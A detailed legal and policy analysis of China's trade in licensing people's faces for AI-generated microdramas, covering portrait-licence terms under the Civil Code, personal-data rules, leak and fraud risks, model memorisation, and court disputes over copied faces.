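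Zhang Xiaomei, a lawyer in Guangdong province, told Chao News that a licence should settle whether the person gets a share of a drama's future profits and whether derivative works need fresh permission. Sellers can't claim a share of profits, or a fee for each use, without knowing where their faces were used. Li Yunkai said participants may have little information about how often their likenesses appear or whether they are due more money. Zheng therefore recommends a right to inspect the accounts. For a 500-yuan licence, an inspection would probably cost more than it recovered, and a simple list of the titles that used the person's face would be more useful.

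The whitelist agreement that Beijing Daily's reporter read, the *Portrait Collection and Platform Entry Service Agreement*, defines its approved scenes in detail. Under "sexy clothing" it lists swimwear, stockings with suspenders, and outfits that bare the back or waist. It also treats tragedy, suspense and dark themes as approved in advance. Because sellers can't refuse requests within the whitelist, this detail mainly helps producers. Another platform asked its users to exclude whole industries, from finance and medicine to catering and entertainment. Someone who wanted to avoid one kind of advertisement would have to give up every job in that industry.

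The platform agreement that forbids sellers from offering cheaper licences elsewhere also bans private deals. Both restrictions last as long as the agreement does, even if the seller takes the photographs down. An actor who has removed her pictures could therefore still be unable to accept a director's offer to pay for her face.

### Unclear clauses under Article 1021

When the parties disagree about what a clause on the use of an image means, Article 1021 requires that it be interpreted in favour of the person portrayed. Suppose a contract covers "an AI drama and related promotion", and the producer puts the seller's face in a skin cream advertisement that runs between episodes. The producer argues that the advertisement promotes the drama, while the seller argues that "promotion" means trailers and posters. Both readings are possible, so the seller's should prevail.

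Article 1021 doesn't help much when a clause is broad but clear. If the contract permits "any commercial use, in any medium, by the company or anyone it chooses", it covers a skin-cream advertisement, with little room for interpretation. Such clauses are a greater risk to sellers than badly written ones.

Article 1021 favours the seller when a clause is unclear. A Guangzhou lawyer surnamed Wang warned in Tang's article that one vague clause can allow a face to be used for any purpose, at any time and in any place. That seems too pessimistic about the law, but it fairly describes what may happen in practice. The producer applies its own reading of the clause from the day it gets the photographs, while the seller benefits from Article 1021 only after finding the use and challenging it.

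### Ending a licence under Article 1022

Article 1022 has separate rules for licences with and without a clear term.

- **No agreed term, or an unclear one:** Either side can end the licence at any time, for any reason, if it gives reasonable notice.
- **An expressly agreed term:** The portrayed person can end the licence early with "just cause", again with reasonable notice. They must compensate the other side for any resulting loss, unless the loss has a cause for which they are not responsible.

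The National People's Congress's Chinese text, which prevails over English translations, requires notice of termination a reasonable time in advance. The translations seem to allow notice after the decision. Only the person portrayed can end a fixed-term licence early for just cause. A producer who wants to leave one early has to rely on the contract or on general contract law.

Under these rules, Dai would have needed just cause to leave after three months, because her offer had a clear term of one year. If the director had left the term out, she could have ended the licence whenever she liked. But a fixed-term licence expires by itself, which helps someone who might forget to end it or lose touch with the buyer.

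The Code doesn't define just cause. Yang Xianbin, a legal scholar in Shanghai, proposes a narrow definition in *论肖像许可使用合同的法定解除* (2024), an article on ending portrait licences. He would limit just cause mainly to cases where continuing the contract has caused the person serious mental harm or is about to. He would also require at least 60 days' notice. In return, a person who ended the contract for their own reasons would owe "appropriate compensation" rather than full damages.

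This is one scholar's proposal, and courts don't have to follow it. It would protect producers from sellers who simply change their minds, but a team can make an AI series in under five days, so a producer could finish a dozen more during the 60 days' notice. Yang's definition also leaves it unclear whether embarrassment at playing a villain would be enough. If the producer has seriously broken the contract, the seller can end it under Article 563, the Code's general rule on breach, without proving mental harm. Where both articles apply, Yang would let the seller choose between them.

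Someone who licensed their face through a platform may have two contracts to end, one with the producer and one with the platform. Removing their photographs from the catalogue does not by itself end either contract. Beijing Daily's reporter found no visible way to close an account on any of the four platforms tested, although several of their agreements promised one. The reporter asked one platform how to close an account and had received no reply by publication. That platform's website gave no telephone number and listed its address as "Chaoyang District, Beijing, xxx", so it would be hard to know where to send formal notice.

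### A perpetual licence for 500 yuan

Suppose a woman accepts a single payment of 500 yuan from a recruiter for unlimited use of her face in AI dramas. Her right to end the licence depends first on how the contract defines its term. If it doesn't mention a term, or refers only to "long-term cooperation", she can end it at any time by giving notice. She wouldn't owe compensation under Article 1022, because its compensation rule applies to licences with an agreed term.

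If the contract describes the licence as "permanent", it is less certain whether the person portrayed can end it without just cause. A producer can argue that she needs just cause because the two sides expressly agreed how long the permission would last. She can argue that a term has to have an end, so a permanent licence has no agreed term. There is a good reason to read it her way, because otherwise a 500-yuan contract could achieve nearly everything that a transfer of the portrait right would, and such transfers are forbidden. But Article 1022 doesn't settle the point, and Article 1021 helps her only if the court finds the wording unclear.

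The case for letting her leave also depends on what "permanent" covers. A producer who licenses a face for one drama needs some assurance that the drama can stay online. If any extra could withdraw, a 500-yuan licence could force a series that cost 50,000 yuan offline. The producer has a much weaker claim to use her face in new dramas forever. A fair contract would therefore set a date after which the producer can't make new footage, and a later date, or no end date, for showing finished work.

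If she ends the licence successfully, her position is strongest on new productions. Once her permission has ended, a producer who generates a fresh series with her recognisable face is using it without consent, which infringes the portrait right, as the Supreme People's Court confirmed in its September opinion on AI disputes. Other uses are more difficult:

- **Finished dramas:** She can argue that every day of streaming is a new use of her image. The producer can reply that she sold permission for that particular drama and that it has already paid her. Article 1022 doesn't state what happens to work that the producer completed before the licence ended.
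- **Sub-licences:** If the contract allowed the producer to pass her likeness on, she may not know who else has it. Those companies may also insist that their own licences are still valid.
- **Trained models:** A producer can delete her photographs and keep a model that still generates her face. She would have difficulty proving that such a model exists. Withdrawing her consent to the processing of her facial data is a separate step.

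Ending the licence early could also cost her more than she earned. If "permanent" counts as an agreed term and she ends the licence for her own reasons, the producer can claim its losses. Generated footage costs about 1 yuan per second, so replacing a minor character who appears in five minutes of a drama would cost 900 to 1,500 yuan if each shot takes three to five attempts. That is two to three times her fee, not counting staff time. If she ends the licence because the producer put her face in a fraudulent advertisement, she has a strong argument that the producer caused the loss and that she owes nothing.

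The Code gives her some useful remedies for misuse. Under Article 995, limitation periods don't apply to a demand to stop infringing her rights, so she can still object to a use that began years ago. Article 997 lets her ask a court for an order before the harm becomes irreparable, if she has evidence. If the producer's breach of contract caused her severe distress, Article 996 lets her claim for that distress as well as for the breach. But she first has to find the drama among tens of thousands of new titles a month and identify its producer, and she may have dealt only with a recruiter in a chat group.

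Zheng proposes that the apps that distribute dramas take on some of this work. They would check licences before release, and use of a face would stop when its licence expired or the seller withdrew. Distributors already ask some producers for proof of permission, so this is more realistic than expecting sellers to watch everything. In the case of a withdrawal, someone would have to tell the app that the licence had ended.

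### Whether a licence leaves people better off

Yile Deng, a Beijing lawyer who handles cases of unauthorised face use, has called the licensing platforms a step towards proper frameworks, according to The Next Web, which cites Rest of World. A licence at least identifies the buyer and records what the seller agreed to, which doesn't happen when pictures are taken from social media. If the buyer goes beyond the agreed terms, the seller has a document to rely on.

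Deng also said that people effectively lose long-term control of their faces once they put them on such a marketplace. In her view, platforms can't prevent unauthorised face swaps, illegal data collection or the later use of images to train models, and the terms are often too vague for a seller to know who will use the likeness or why. Zheng similarly told Beijing Daily that the industry has found ways to sell faces but not yet to manage them afterwards.

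A bad licence can leave someone worse off than having none. If she complains after signing a broad perpetual licence, the producer can point to her signature, and the dispute is then about how much she consented to. A producer who had copied her photographs without a licence would have no such defence. A narrow licence for one drama carries much less of this risk, so Deng's qualified approval makes sense for project licences but not for lifetime buyouts.

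The lawyers largely agree on what a good contract contains. Wang wants bans on pornography, false advertising and illegal material, with compensation for violations. Kuai adds ways to trace a face and possibly fresh consent or payment for continued commercial use. Zhang advises against signing vague "exclusive" or "permanent" terms. She warns that companies may exploit newcomers' fear of missing a chance by offering tiny fees, very long terms and no right to review the role. This advice is sound, but it only helps people who can get the other side to negotiate. Joey Wang could obtain a licence with a limited use, a specified age range and an end date, while Dai couldn't get the director to discuss a form.

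Default rules would do more for people in Dai's position. A regulator could, for example, require a standard licence that covers one named work and excludes model training unless the seller agrees to it separately. Platforms could also adopt this licence, as New Claw and ActID partly do by asking for a new authorisation for each project. Recruiters in chat groups would have less reason to use it unless distributors refused dramas that lacked it.

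### The American comparison

American performers have made similar deals. The New York Times reported that TikTok paid Scott Jacqmein, an actor in Dallas, $750 to use his image in AI avatars that advertisers could use to promote their products. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, that is about 5,100 yuan, or roughly ten times New Claw's minimum. The practice has since spread to American microdramas. gen-ai.news' *Is selling an AI version of your face to this microdrama startup* (2026) describes an actor's deal with a company that trains a generative model on the performer's appearance, a more lasting use than supplying reference images for a single production.

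The 2023 film and television contract negotiated by SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, requires producers to get an actor's clear consent for a digital replica and to give a reasonably specific description of its intended use. If a producer makes a replica of a day performer during a job and uses it in the same production, it pays for the days the actor would have had to work in person. The closest equivalent to Chinese face licensing is a replica made from existing material without employing the actor. The producer still needs consent and has to bargain over the fee, but the contract sets no minimum. The union's 2025 video game contract lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike.

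Union terms don't protect someone who makes a private deal outside them, but a California law protects some of these people. Since 2025, it has made a replica clause in a performer's contract unenforceable if the clause lets a replica do work the performer would have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them. The law goes further than Article 1021, which would give a Chinese seller the more favourable reading of an unclear clause.

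The legal starting point also differs in the United States, where many states treat the right of publicity, which covers the commercial use of a person's identity, at least partly as property that its owner can transfer. In the law-review note *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, Mundy-Jackson (2026) argues on grounds of personhood and privacy as well as publicity that judges should be sceptical of licences for AI-generated performances. Such scepticism would bring American courts closer to the principle in Article 992 that a person can't fully part with the right to their own face.

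## What happens to facial data after upload

After a seller ends a portrait licence, a platform, a producer and the company that runs the producer's video model may all still have copies of her photographs. Her rights over those copies come mainly from the Personal Information Protection Law. They are fairly strong against a company she can name, but finding out who has the data is much harder.

### The copies and who holds them

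Along with photographs, a platform collects the seller's name, identity-card number and mobile number, and perhaps a recording of the liveness test. These records tie a face to a legal identity, which a selfie on social media often doesn't. Each later step adds copies, some in forms the seller never sees.

| Copy | Who probably holds it | What deletion would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Identity details and liveness recording | The platform, and any company that runs the check for it | Erasing both companies' records, unless another law requires them to keep some |
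| Original photographs | The platform or recruiter | Erasing stored files and backups as well as the catalogue page |
| Face embeddings | Anyone whose software compares or encodes faces | A separate deletion, because the numbers remain after the photograph has gone |
| Full-resolution files | Each producer that licensed the face | Each producer erasing its downloads, including copies on staff computers |
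| Character sheets | The producer, sometimes in a library for later series | Erasing the generated views as well as the photographs |
| Reference images | The company that runs the video model | Erasing the uploads and any cached copies |
| Finished episodes | Distribution apps, and viewers who saved them | Taking the episodes down, which leaves viewers' copies untouched |
| Fine-tuned model, if anyone made one | Whoever trained it | Erasing the weights and every copy of them |

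The table follows from how platforms deliver files and how studios build characters, since no known audit shows what these companies keep.

*Illustration.* A woman lists her face on one platform and licenses it to three producers.

- If each producer uses a different company's video model, 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 organisations have received her pictures.
- If all three use the same company's model, the total is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

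When she takes down her profile, the platform can erase only its own copies, and four to six other organisations have to erase theirs.

### Consent to collect a face and pass it on

The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021) sets out companies' main duties. Article 28 defines sensitive personal information as data whose leak or illegal use could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property, and lists biometrics as an example. Companies may process such data only for a specific purpose, when necessary, and under strict protection.

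The face photos sold in this trade seem to count as sensitive data, even though a company could argue that an ordinary portrait isn't biometric data until software measures the face. The definition of sensitive data depends on the likely harm, and a leak of someone's name with close-ups of their face from every side could clearly cause harm. Lawyers and New Claw itself already treat facial data as sensitive.

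Before collecting facial data, a company has to give its name and contact details and explain why it wants the data, how long it will keep it and how the processing may affect the person. It also needs separate consent under Article 29, so agreement to the general terms isn't enough. Recruiters in chat groups have the same duties. A recruiter who asks for a bare-faced photograph before discussing terms has probably broken several of these rules.

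Under Article 23, a platform that passes a face to a producer must tell the seller who the producer is, how to contact it and what it will do with the data, and must get another separate consent from the seller. A blanket consent at registration can't meet this requirement, because the platform doesn't yet know who will buy the face. The project-by-project approvals at New Claw and ActID fit the rule if each request names the producer.

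Under Article 21, a producer can hire a contractor to process a face without asking the seller again, but it must agree with the contractor on the purpose and period of the processing and supervise the work. The contractor must return or delete the data when the contract ends. A video-model company that only generates the clips a producer orders would probably count as a contractor. If it kept the reference images to train its own models, it would be using them for its own purpose and would need the seller's separate consent. Article 21 doesn't require the producer to name its contractors, so the seller may never learn which company received her pictures.

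A company can't escape responsibility by outsourcing the work. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) describes two judgments from June 2024 in which the Beijing Internet Court held an app's operator liable for using other people's videos as face-swap templates, even though another company had done the swapping.

Companies must also assess the risks before they process sensitive data, and keep a record of the processing. *人工智能月刊* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that Chinese police penalised a supplier of AI training data in September 2025 for handling facial data without an assessment. No similar case against a face-licensing platform is known.

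Some of these platforms may not last because they make so few sales. If one goes bankrupt or merges, Article 22 lets it transfer its data, but it must tell people who the recipient is. The recipient takes over the platform's duties and needs new consent to use the data for a different purpose. A company the sellers never chose could therefore end up with their facial data, though it couldn't lawfully start training models on it without their consent.

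### Withdrawal and deletion

A seller can withdraw consent under Article 15 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, and companies must make withdrawal convenient. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. The company must then erase the data under Article 47, which also requires erasure once the company has achieved its purpose or the storage period has ended. If the company refuses, the seller can sue under Article 50.

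Beijing Daily's reporter found that platforms don't always make it easy to leave. A seller who can't close her account could start by requesting the data the platform holds about her, which Article 45 entitles her to see and copy. She might learn from the reply which pictures the platform kept and whether it stored anything from the liveness test.

A producer may be able to keep using a face after the seller withdraws consent. Article 13 allows a company to process a person's data without consent when it needs the data to perform a contract with that person. A producer halfway through a drama could argue that its licence with the seller is such a contract. This argument wouldn't cover a second drama or model training, because neither is necessary to perform a contract for the first drama.

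Article 16 bars a company from refusing someone a service because they withhold consent to data processing, unless the service needs that processing. A platform can list a face and arrange licences without training a model on it, so it shouldn't make consent to training a condition of joining.

Article 47 makes an exception when deletion is technically difficult: the company may keep the data but must stop all processing except storage and security measures. This is workable for a backup because the platform can leave the old copy in place and never restore the face to its catalogue. A LoRA trained on one person is a separate file that its owner can easily delete, so the exception shouldn't apply to it.

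It is unclear how the exception applies to a general video model trained on a seller's pictures among millions of others. If the model's weights still contain her personal information, running the model arguably counts as processing it, and the company would have to stop. The company would probably deny that the weights contain anything about her in particular. No Chinese court is known to have settled the question.

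Lawyers advise companies to deal with these questions in the contract. In *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide for retailers that want digital copies of performers, Huang Chunlin says a company's need for stable permission conflicts with the performer's right to withdraw it. He suggests that contracts state how the company will delete the data, when it will take the digital person offline, and what will happen to old footage and model parameters. The same terms would suit a microdrama licence.

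### Rules on facial recognition and digital humans

Four other sets of Chinese rules might seem to apply to face licensing.

| Rules | Status | What they cover in this trade |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-synthesis provisions | In force since January 2023 | Services that generate images and virtual people |
| Facial recognition measures | In force since 1 June 2025 | Identity checks and face matching |
| Rules on AI companions | In force since 15 July 2026 | Nothing in an ordinary drama |
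| Digital-human measures | Draft; comments closed on 6 May 2026 | Probably producers and video-model companies |

The law firm Han Kun's guide *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) lists image generation and virtual-person generation among the services that the deep-synthesis provisions cover. The provisions apply more clearly to a company running a video model than to a platform that only supplies photographs. Merits & Tree reports that regulators enforced the provisions in September 2025 by having a face-swap app removed from app stores, because its operator had neither carried out a safety assessment nor labelled the results.

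China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), translated into English by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, cover only technology that uses facial information "to distinguish an individual's identity". Hunton's *China Releases New Rules Regarding the Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) describes the scope in the same way. The measures cover a platform that uses face matching to verify a new seller, but a producer that uses her photographs to create a villain isn't identifying anyone. Kuai's Lowy Institute article distinguishes recognition, which establishes who a person is, from generation, which it sums up with the question "what can this face do?"

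ActID's promise to protect portraits could subject it to more of the measures' requirements. If its software searches videos for a seller's face, it is using facial recognition. The platform would then need to keep the face on the recognition device unless the seller had separately agreed to have it sent online. Once a company stores the facial information of 100,000 people in this way, it must also file details with the authorities. Mirafans says it had just over 10,000 users in October, far below that threshold.

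The measures exempt facial recognition used for research or algorithm training, but a company that trains a model on sellers' faces still has to comply with the Personal Information Protection Law. CSET calls the exemption a loophole that allows "apparently unrestricted use" for those purposes, which overstates its effect.

China's internet regulator published draft measures on digital humans on 3 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026) lists the draft as still under review after the consultation, and no final version is known. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* reports that the draft would require security assessments, algorithm filing and stronger data protection.

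The draft may cover drama characters, depending on whether its definition of a digital human joins the listed features with "and" or "or". Tang Zhexiao (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, gives the definition in English as a virtual figure with voice, behaviour, interaction capability "and personality". A drama character can't interact with viewers, so this wording might exclude it. But Huang's summary of the Chinese text ends the list with "or", and he counts non-interactive figures as digital humans. On his reading, the draft would cover a microdrama character made from a seller's photographs, and Article 7 would require separate consent to the use of her sensitive data for modelling or image generation. Current law already requires this in general terms, but the draft would leave producers less room to argue.

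China's rules on AI companions don't help people who sell their faces, because the rules apply to services offering "sustained emotional interaction", such as chatbots that act as friends, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

### Leaks

China has an established illegal market for faces. *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025), a People's Daily article, reports that illegal platforms have sold facial information for 0.5 yuan a face, a thousandth of New Claw's minimum price. At 0.5 yuan each, one picture of each of Mirafans' 10,000 users would sell for about 5,000 yuan.

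A thief would presumably get more for a seller's full record, with photographs from several angles, an identity-card number and a telephone number. A fraudster could also use a voice recording, such as the one Li Yi supplied with her pictures, in ways that photographs don't allow.

The law requires companies to protect the data with measures such as encryption, to limit which staff can see it, and to prepare for a breach. Small companies may find this hard, and the files are exposed once they leave the platform. Mirafans' joint site deals with producers through WeChat. If staff also send the pictures there, copies will remain on people's phones after the platform has erased its own.

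There are no known data leaks from face-licensing platforms. The evidence so far is that criminals buy and use stolen faces, and that these platforms hold data that criminals could use.

### Fraud and face-based identity checks

On 8 October, Beijing's market regulator warned that criminals take selfies, videos and voices from social platforms and use AI to create avatars and clone voices, Sixth Tone reports. They can do this to people who have never licensed their faces. A licence adds less risk for someone who already posts a lot of video than for someone with few pictures online.

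Li Yunkai said that people who license their likenesses could have little control over whether those likenesses appear in misleading advertisements or scams. A fraudulent advertisement needs only a convincing face, so a single licensed producer with good photographs could make one. A scam aimed at the seller's family would need more, including a voice and some knowledge of her life. A platform's profile and identity records could supply part of that.

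Criminals have also got past identity checks that rely on a face. BTW Media reports that a Chinese court sentenced four people to 12 to 14 months in prison for illegally handling over 2,000 pieces of personal information, from which they gained more than $15,000. One suspect said getting past a face check could give criminals access to someone's WeChat account, including chats, payment records and movements.

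The case shows that these attacks are possible, but nothing connects it to licensed photographs. Many checks look for signs of a living person, so an ordinary portrait should not pass them. Recordings from these liveness tests are therefore more sensitive, and a platform has little need to keep them after it has approved an account. Sellers can reduce their exposure by logging in another way where one exists. Article 10 of the facial recognition measures requires organisations to offer a reasonable alternative to anyone who refuses a face check.

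### Reuse in training

Li Yunkai warned that withdrawing permission may not undo the effects of training a model on the data. How serious this is depends on the kind of training.

A model fine-tuned on one seller's photographs is meant to reproduce her likeness, but a general model trained on a few of them among millions of other pictures is much less likely to do so. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) tested the image model Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in its training data. It recovered about a hundred near-copies, more than half of which showed a recognisable person. This is a tiny share, even though the researchers chose the pictures most likely to be reproduced.

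Video models can also memorise their training data. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024), Chen and colleagues recovered training videos from every model they tested, using prompts chosen as likely to trigger copying. They tested open models, so the results don't show how often Seedance would reproduce its training videos.

Repetition makes copying more likely, so a finished drama may expose a seller more than her original photographs do. The producer may have only six pictures of her, but if her face is used for the lead in a hundred episodes and other accounts repost the clips, a company collecting videos for training could gather thousands of frames of it. An extra who is on screen for a few seconds is much less exposed.

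Developers can retrain a model without someone's data, but this is expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model so that it stops producing a particular person or subject. Rusanovsky and colleagues found in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) that such methods leave information behind. With the right starting noise, they could still make an image model generate what the methods were meant to remove. These methods can still make misuse harder, because an ordinary user is unlikely to find that noise by accident, but they don't delete the data in the sense most people would understand.

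The Supreme People's Court addressed AI training in its September opinions on AI disputes. Lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that training on personal information that is already public generally isn't an infringement if the use stays within reasonable limits and the person hasn't expressly objected. A company still needs consent if the processing significantly affects the person. Courts should consider how sensitive the information is and which uses the person could have expected.

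Photographs that a seller uploads privately aren't public, so a company that trains on them can't rely on this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers her face in a published drama. She could strengthen her position by objecting in writing to its use for training, although she would need to know which companies to write to. A licence clause forbidding training would be simpler, at least against the producer.

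Even with a good legal argument, a seller would struggle to show that a model had learned from her pictures. Under the court's opinions, judges can order developers to produce training records in copyright cases, but Zhao doesn't describe an equivalent for personal data. Article 69 of the law, in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), helps her somewhat by requiring a company to prove it wasn't at fault if its processing infringed her rights and caused harm. But she still has to show that the company processed her data.

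### Reported harm and Xiao Lin's decision

Sellers have complained about the lack of orders, but no known report describes a platform leaking a licensed seller's data, a fraudster using her photographs, or a company adding her face to a training set without permission. The lawyers Yile Deng and Li Yunkai described such risks, but neither gave an example involving a licensed seller.

This is only weak evidence that the trade is safe. Producers had licensed few faces by the autumn, and most of those licences were a few months old. A victim of fraud would also struggle to tell whether the criminal got her picture from a platform, a producer or her own social media account. Face blending makes the source even harder to trace. Zhang Peng, a researcher at Nanjing Normal University, told Jiang that watermarks and databases of authorised uses could help. But faces could also leak from such a database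 if it stored them.

Xiao Lin, 25, learned about face licensing from promotional social media posts, which had attracted many people who wanted to try it. She told Li that she considered joining but decided against it because of security concerns.

Her decision not to join was reasonable given how little she was likely to earn. She would have had to hand over her identity details and a full set of photographs even if nobody bought a licence. She can still sign up later if the platforms prove trustworthy, but once she uploads her photographs, she can't be sure of getting every copy deleted.

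## Faces used without permission, and how courts and platforms respond

Xiao Lin kept her photographs off the licensing platforms, but producers can still copy people's pictures from social media and use their faces in AI dramas. In late March 2026, two people said the makers of a hit series on Hongguo had done this to them.

### *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*

Christine Li, a 26-year-old model and influencer in Hangzhou, heard about the series from her fans and found that a character with her face was shown slapping women and mistreating animals. According to *When imitation is not the best flattery*, an AFP report in The Star, she recognised a set of photographs from two years earlier that she had posted online. The character's husband resembled a stylist of traditional Chinese clothing and make-up who uses the pseudonym Baicai. He had posted pictures of himself in costume on Xiaohongshu,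 and was upset to see himself as a "sleazy" villain.

Christine Li is probably the model whom Beijing Daily calls Qihai. In *My face turned into raw material without consent*, a report for the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, Park (2026) names the accusers as Baicai and a model called "Chi Hai". AFP also describes one model and one stylist. Christine Li and Qihai should therefore count as one case.

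Park reports that a studio in Chengdu made the series, which had over 40 million views by the end of March. Baicai wrote that the character's clothing, accessories and make-up were the same as his own. This makes copying much more likely than a chance resemblance, because a model that happened to generate a similar face would be unlikely to generate the same outfit too.

The series stayed online for days after the two complained, while someone quietly replaced the disputed characters. IT Times' *赵丽颖起诉红果短剧 AI“盗脸”风波何时止？* (2026) reports that the producer had a 72-hour review period to show it had used its source material lawfully, but gave no valid evidence. Hongguo removed the series in early April and barred the producer from uploading for 15 days. A series takes under five days to make, so the producer could have finished three more during the ban and uploaded them afterwards.

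Li told AFP that she planned to sue the makers and Hongguo, but she first had to find out who the makers were. A verified Douyin account that had published the series pointed to one company, and an official filing system listed another. Her lawyer, Yijie Zhao, said producers can hide by registering temporary companies, and that some allegedly use servers abroad. There is no known report of a lawsuit or a verdict. Baicai had not sued by April, and in November IT Times wrote that the producer had still given him no direct answer.

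Another model got further by negotiating. Cao reports that the model, surnamed Ma, and a photographer complained in March about an AI fantasy drama with over 23 million views. The streaming platform took it down, and the two sides later settled on compensation for both portrait rights and copyright. The photographer's involvement probably helped, because the copyright claim didn't depend on whether viewers recognised Ma.

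### The Beijing ruling

On 23 March, just before the dispute over *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*, the Beijing Internet Court disclosed a ruling in favour of an actress whose likeness had appeared in a 90-minute AI drama. Zhao Qi, the judge who decided the case, told Cao that viewers thought the actress had performed in the drama and discussed it online. She sued the production company and another company that had streamed the drama.

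Article 1018 of the Civil Code defines a portrait as an external image, in any medium, by which others can identify a specific person. Article 1019 forbids anyone to make, use or publish that image without the person's consent, unless the law provides otherwise. It also forbids infringing a person's portrait rights by forging their image with information technology. The court's test of whether the public can recognize the person follows from Article 1018, which doesn't require an exact copy.

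The production company said the resemblance was a coincidence. It claimed that it had used only generic prompts such as "pretty journalist", and that a likeness to somebody was "statistically probable". It also said she had suffered no harm because it had removed the segment soon after she complained.

The court asked the companies to demonstrate the production process, but they failed to do so, citing technical and account problems. Running the prompt again would have proved little, because a model starts from random noise and produces a different face each time. To show how it made a face, an honest producer needs to have kept the original prompts, settings and reference images. Only the companies could have held such records, so it was reasonable for the court to expect them.

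The streaming company argued that it had bought the distribution rights and had created nothing. Zhao held the company responsible too, for failing to review the drama. A distributor's contract with a producer covers the copyright in the drama, but the producer can't pass on consent that the actress never gave.

The court ordered both companies to apologise on their video platforms and to compensate the actress. No known account gives the amount.

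The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Even the "typical cases" that Chinese courts publish are guidance rather than precedent, according to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*. The Supreme People's Court gave the recognition test national standing on 7 September, in its opinions on AI disputes. Beijing lawyer Wu Xiaolin summed up the standard as "identifiable equals infringement" (Chen, 2026, *China’s top court sets rules for AI deepfakes*).

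That slogan leaves out part of the rule, which is quoted in Beijing News' commentary *一张“融出来”的明星脸，藏不住侵权的本质* (2026). The rule applies to someone who uses AI to process a person's name or portrait without consent, generates a recognisable digital figure and then uses or publishes it. Under this wording, a recognisable likeness isn't enough if the producer never processed the person's name or portrait. A producer can therefore still claim that the resemblance is a coincidence, and the outcome may depend on who has to prove where the face came from.

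### Chance resemblance and the burden of proof

A producer can more plausibly claim that a resemblance is coincidental when the person is famous, because a model can generate a face like a star's without being prompted to, as Ziming found with Xiao Zhan. But producers also have the most reason to copy famous faces.

The case of an advertising actress surnamed Feng shows how hard the question is for an ordinary person. In late July she came across an AI comic-style drama whose heroine seemed to have her mouth, nose, ears and face shape. She thought the loose strands of hair in one shot fell exactly as they did in a portrait she had posted two years before. Jimu News' *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门"* (2026) reports that she then found an employee of the production company among her WeChat contacts.

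The company denied using Feng's likeness. An employee told her that it had several hundred artists, most of whom had signed AI portrait licences, so it did not need a stranger's face. The company refused to show her its prompts and instead sent two copyright certificates, which establish who owns a drama but not where a face in it came from. The drama's creator said she had given the production records to the video platform, which found no infringement. In August the company replaced the heroine's face, and by the end of the month Feng had received notice that it was suing her for damaging its reputation.

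Producers release about 60,000 microdramas a month, nearly all made with AI. Suppose that each has five leading characters and that one generated face in a million looks enough like Feng's to alarm her.

- New leading faces each month: 60,000 × 5 = 300,000.
- Expected accidental doubles of Feng: 300,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.3 a month, or about one every three months.

The one-in-a-million rate is a guess, and many titles have drawn characters. Still, at this volume accidental doubles must turn up regularly, so a similar face is weak evidence of copying. The hair and the WeChat contact make Feng's suspicion more reasonable, although she looked for the contact only after she became suspicious. Baicai's evidence was stronger because a whole outfit matched. The drama's creator said she replaced the old face because of the controversy, so the change doesn't settle whether it was copied.

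Shen Xie, a legal scholar at Jimei University, argues in China Daily's *'Face theft' faces a price* (2026) that courts should presume infringement when a character is readily identifiable as a specific person, and should not accept "accidental resemblance" as a defence. Under his proposal, producers would have to prove that they had permission, and platforms that they had effective filters.

The first half of this proposal is sound, since only the producer knows what went into the model. But refusing to hear evidence of coincidence goes too far, because it would punish a producer whose complete records show that the face was invented. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold those records altogether, since a producer can show them to a judge without publishing them. Feng's opponents say they have already shown theirs to a platform.

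### What a victim can win

The Guangzhou Internet Court has heard around 700 cases in three years over the unauthorised use of faces, according to The Next Web, citing Rest of World. AI microdramas became common only in 2026, so most of the cases probably concern other uses, such as advertisements and face-swap apps. The typical award is not known.

Lawyers told AFP that someone like Christine Li would probably receive little compensation, because an ordinary person's likeness has limited commercial value. The licensing platforms may make this worse, because a producer who has copied a face could point to hundreds of listings at 500 yuan and argue that the victim lost only that much. The Civil Code also lets courts consider what the infringer gained, which could be far more for a series with 40 million views, but the victim would have to show how much of that income came from their face.

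Low awards don't deter copying. Suppose a licence costs F yuan and a share p of unlicensed uses ends in an award of D yuan. Leaving aside legal costs and takedowns, copying is more expensive than licensing, on average, only if:

p × D > F

If a licence costs 500 yuan and one in every 20 unlicensed uses leads to a successful claim, the award would have to exceed 500 / 0.05 = 10,000 yuan for unlicensed use to cost more than a licence on average. The China Daily editorial *AI misusers must face harsher music* (2026) argues that by the time a platform removes a drama, its creators have already profited and can continue under another name. Shen suggests punitive damages for deliberate copying, which would raise the award, D. Better detection would raise the chance of a successful claim, p.

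Celebrities can ask for much more. The actress Zhao Liying has sued Hongguo's operator, its parent company and an individual surnamed Shi for 810,000 yuan, including her legal costs, according to 三立娛樂星聞's *有夠狂！趙麗穎連抖音母公司也一起告 求償400萬、4.3萬部短劇慘遭清洗* (2026). She alleges that dramas on Hongguo swapped or blended her features into characters, and that some used her picture on their covers. The covers should be the easiest part to prove, because a photograph of her can't be a chance resemblance.

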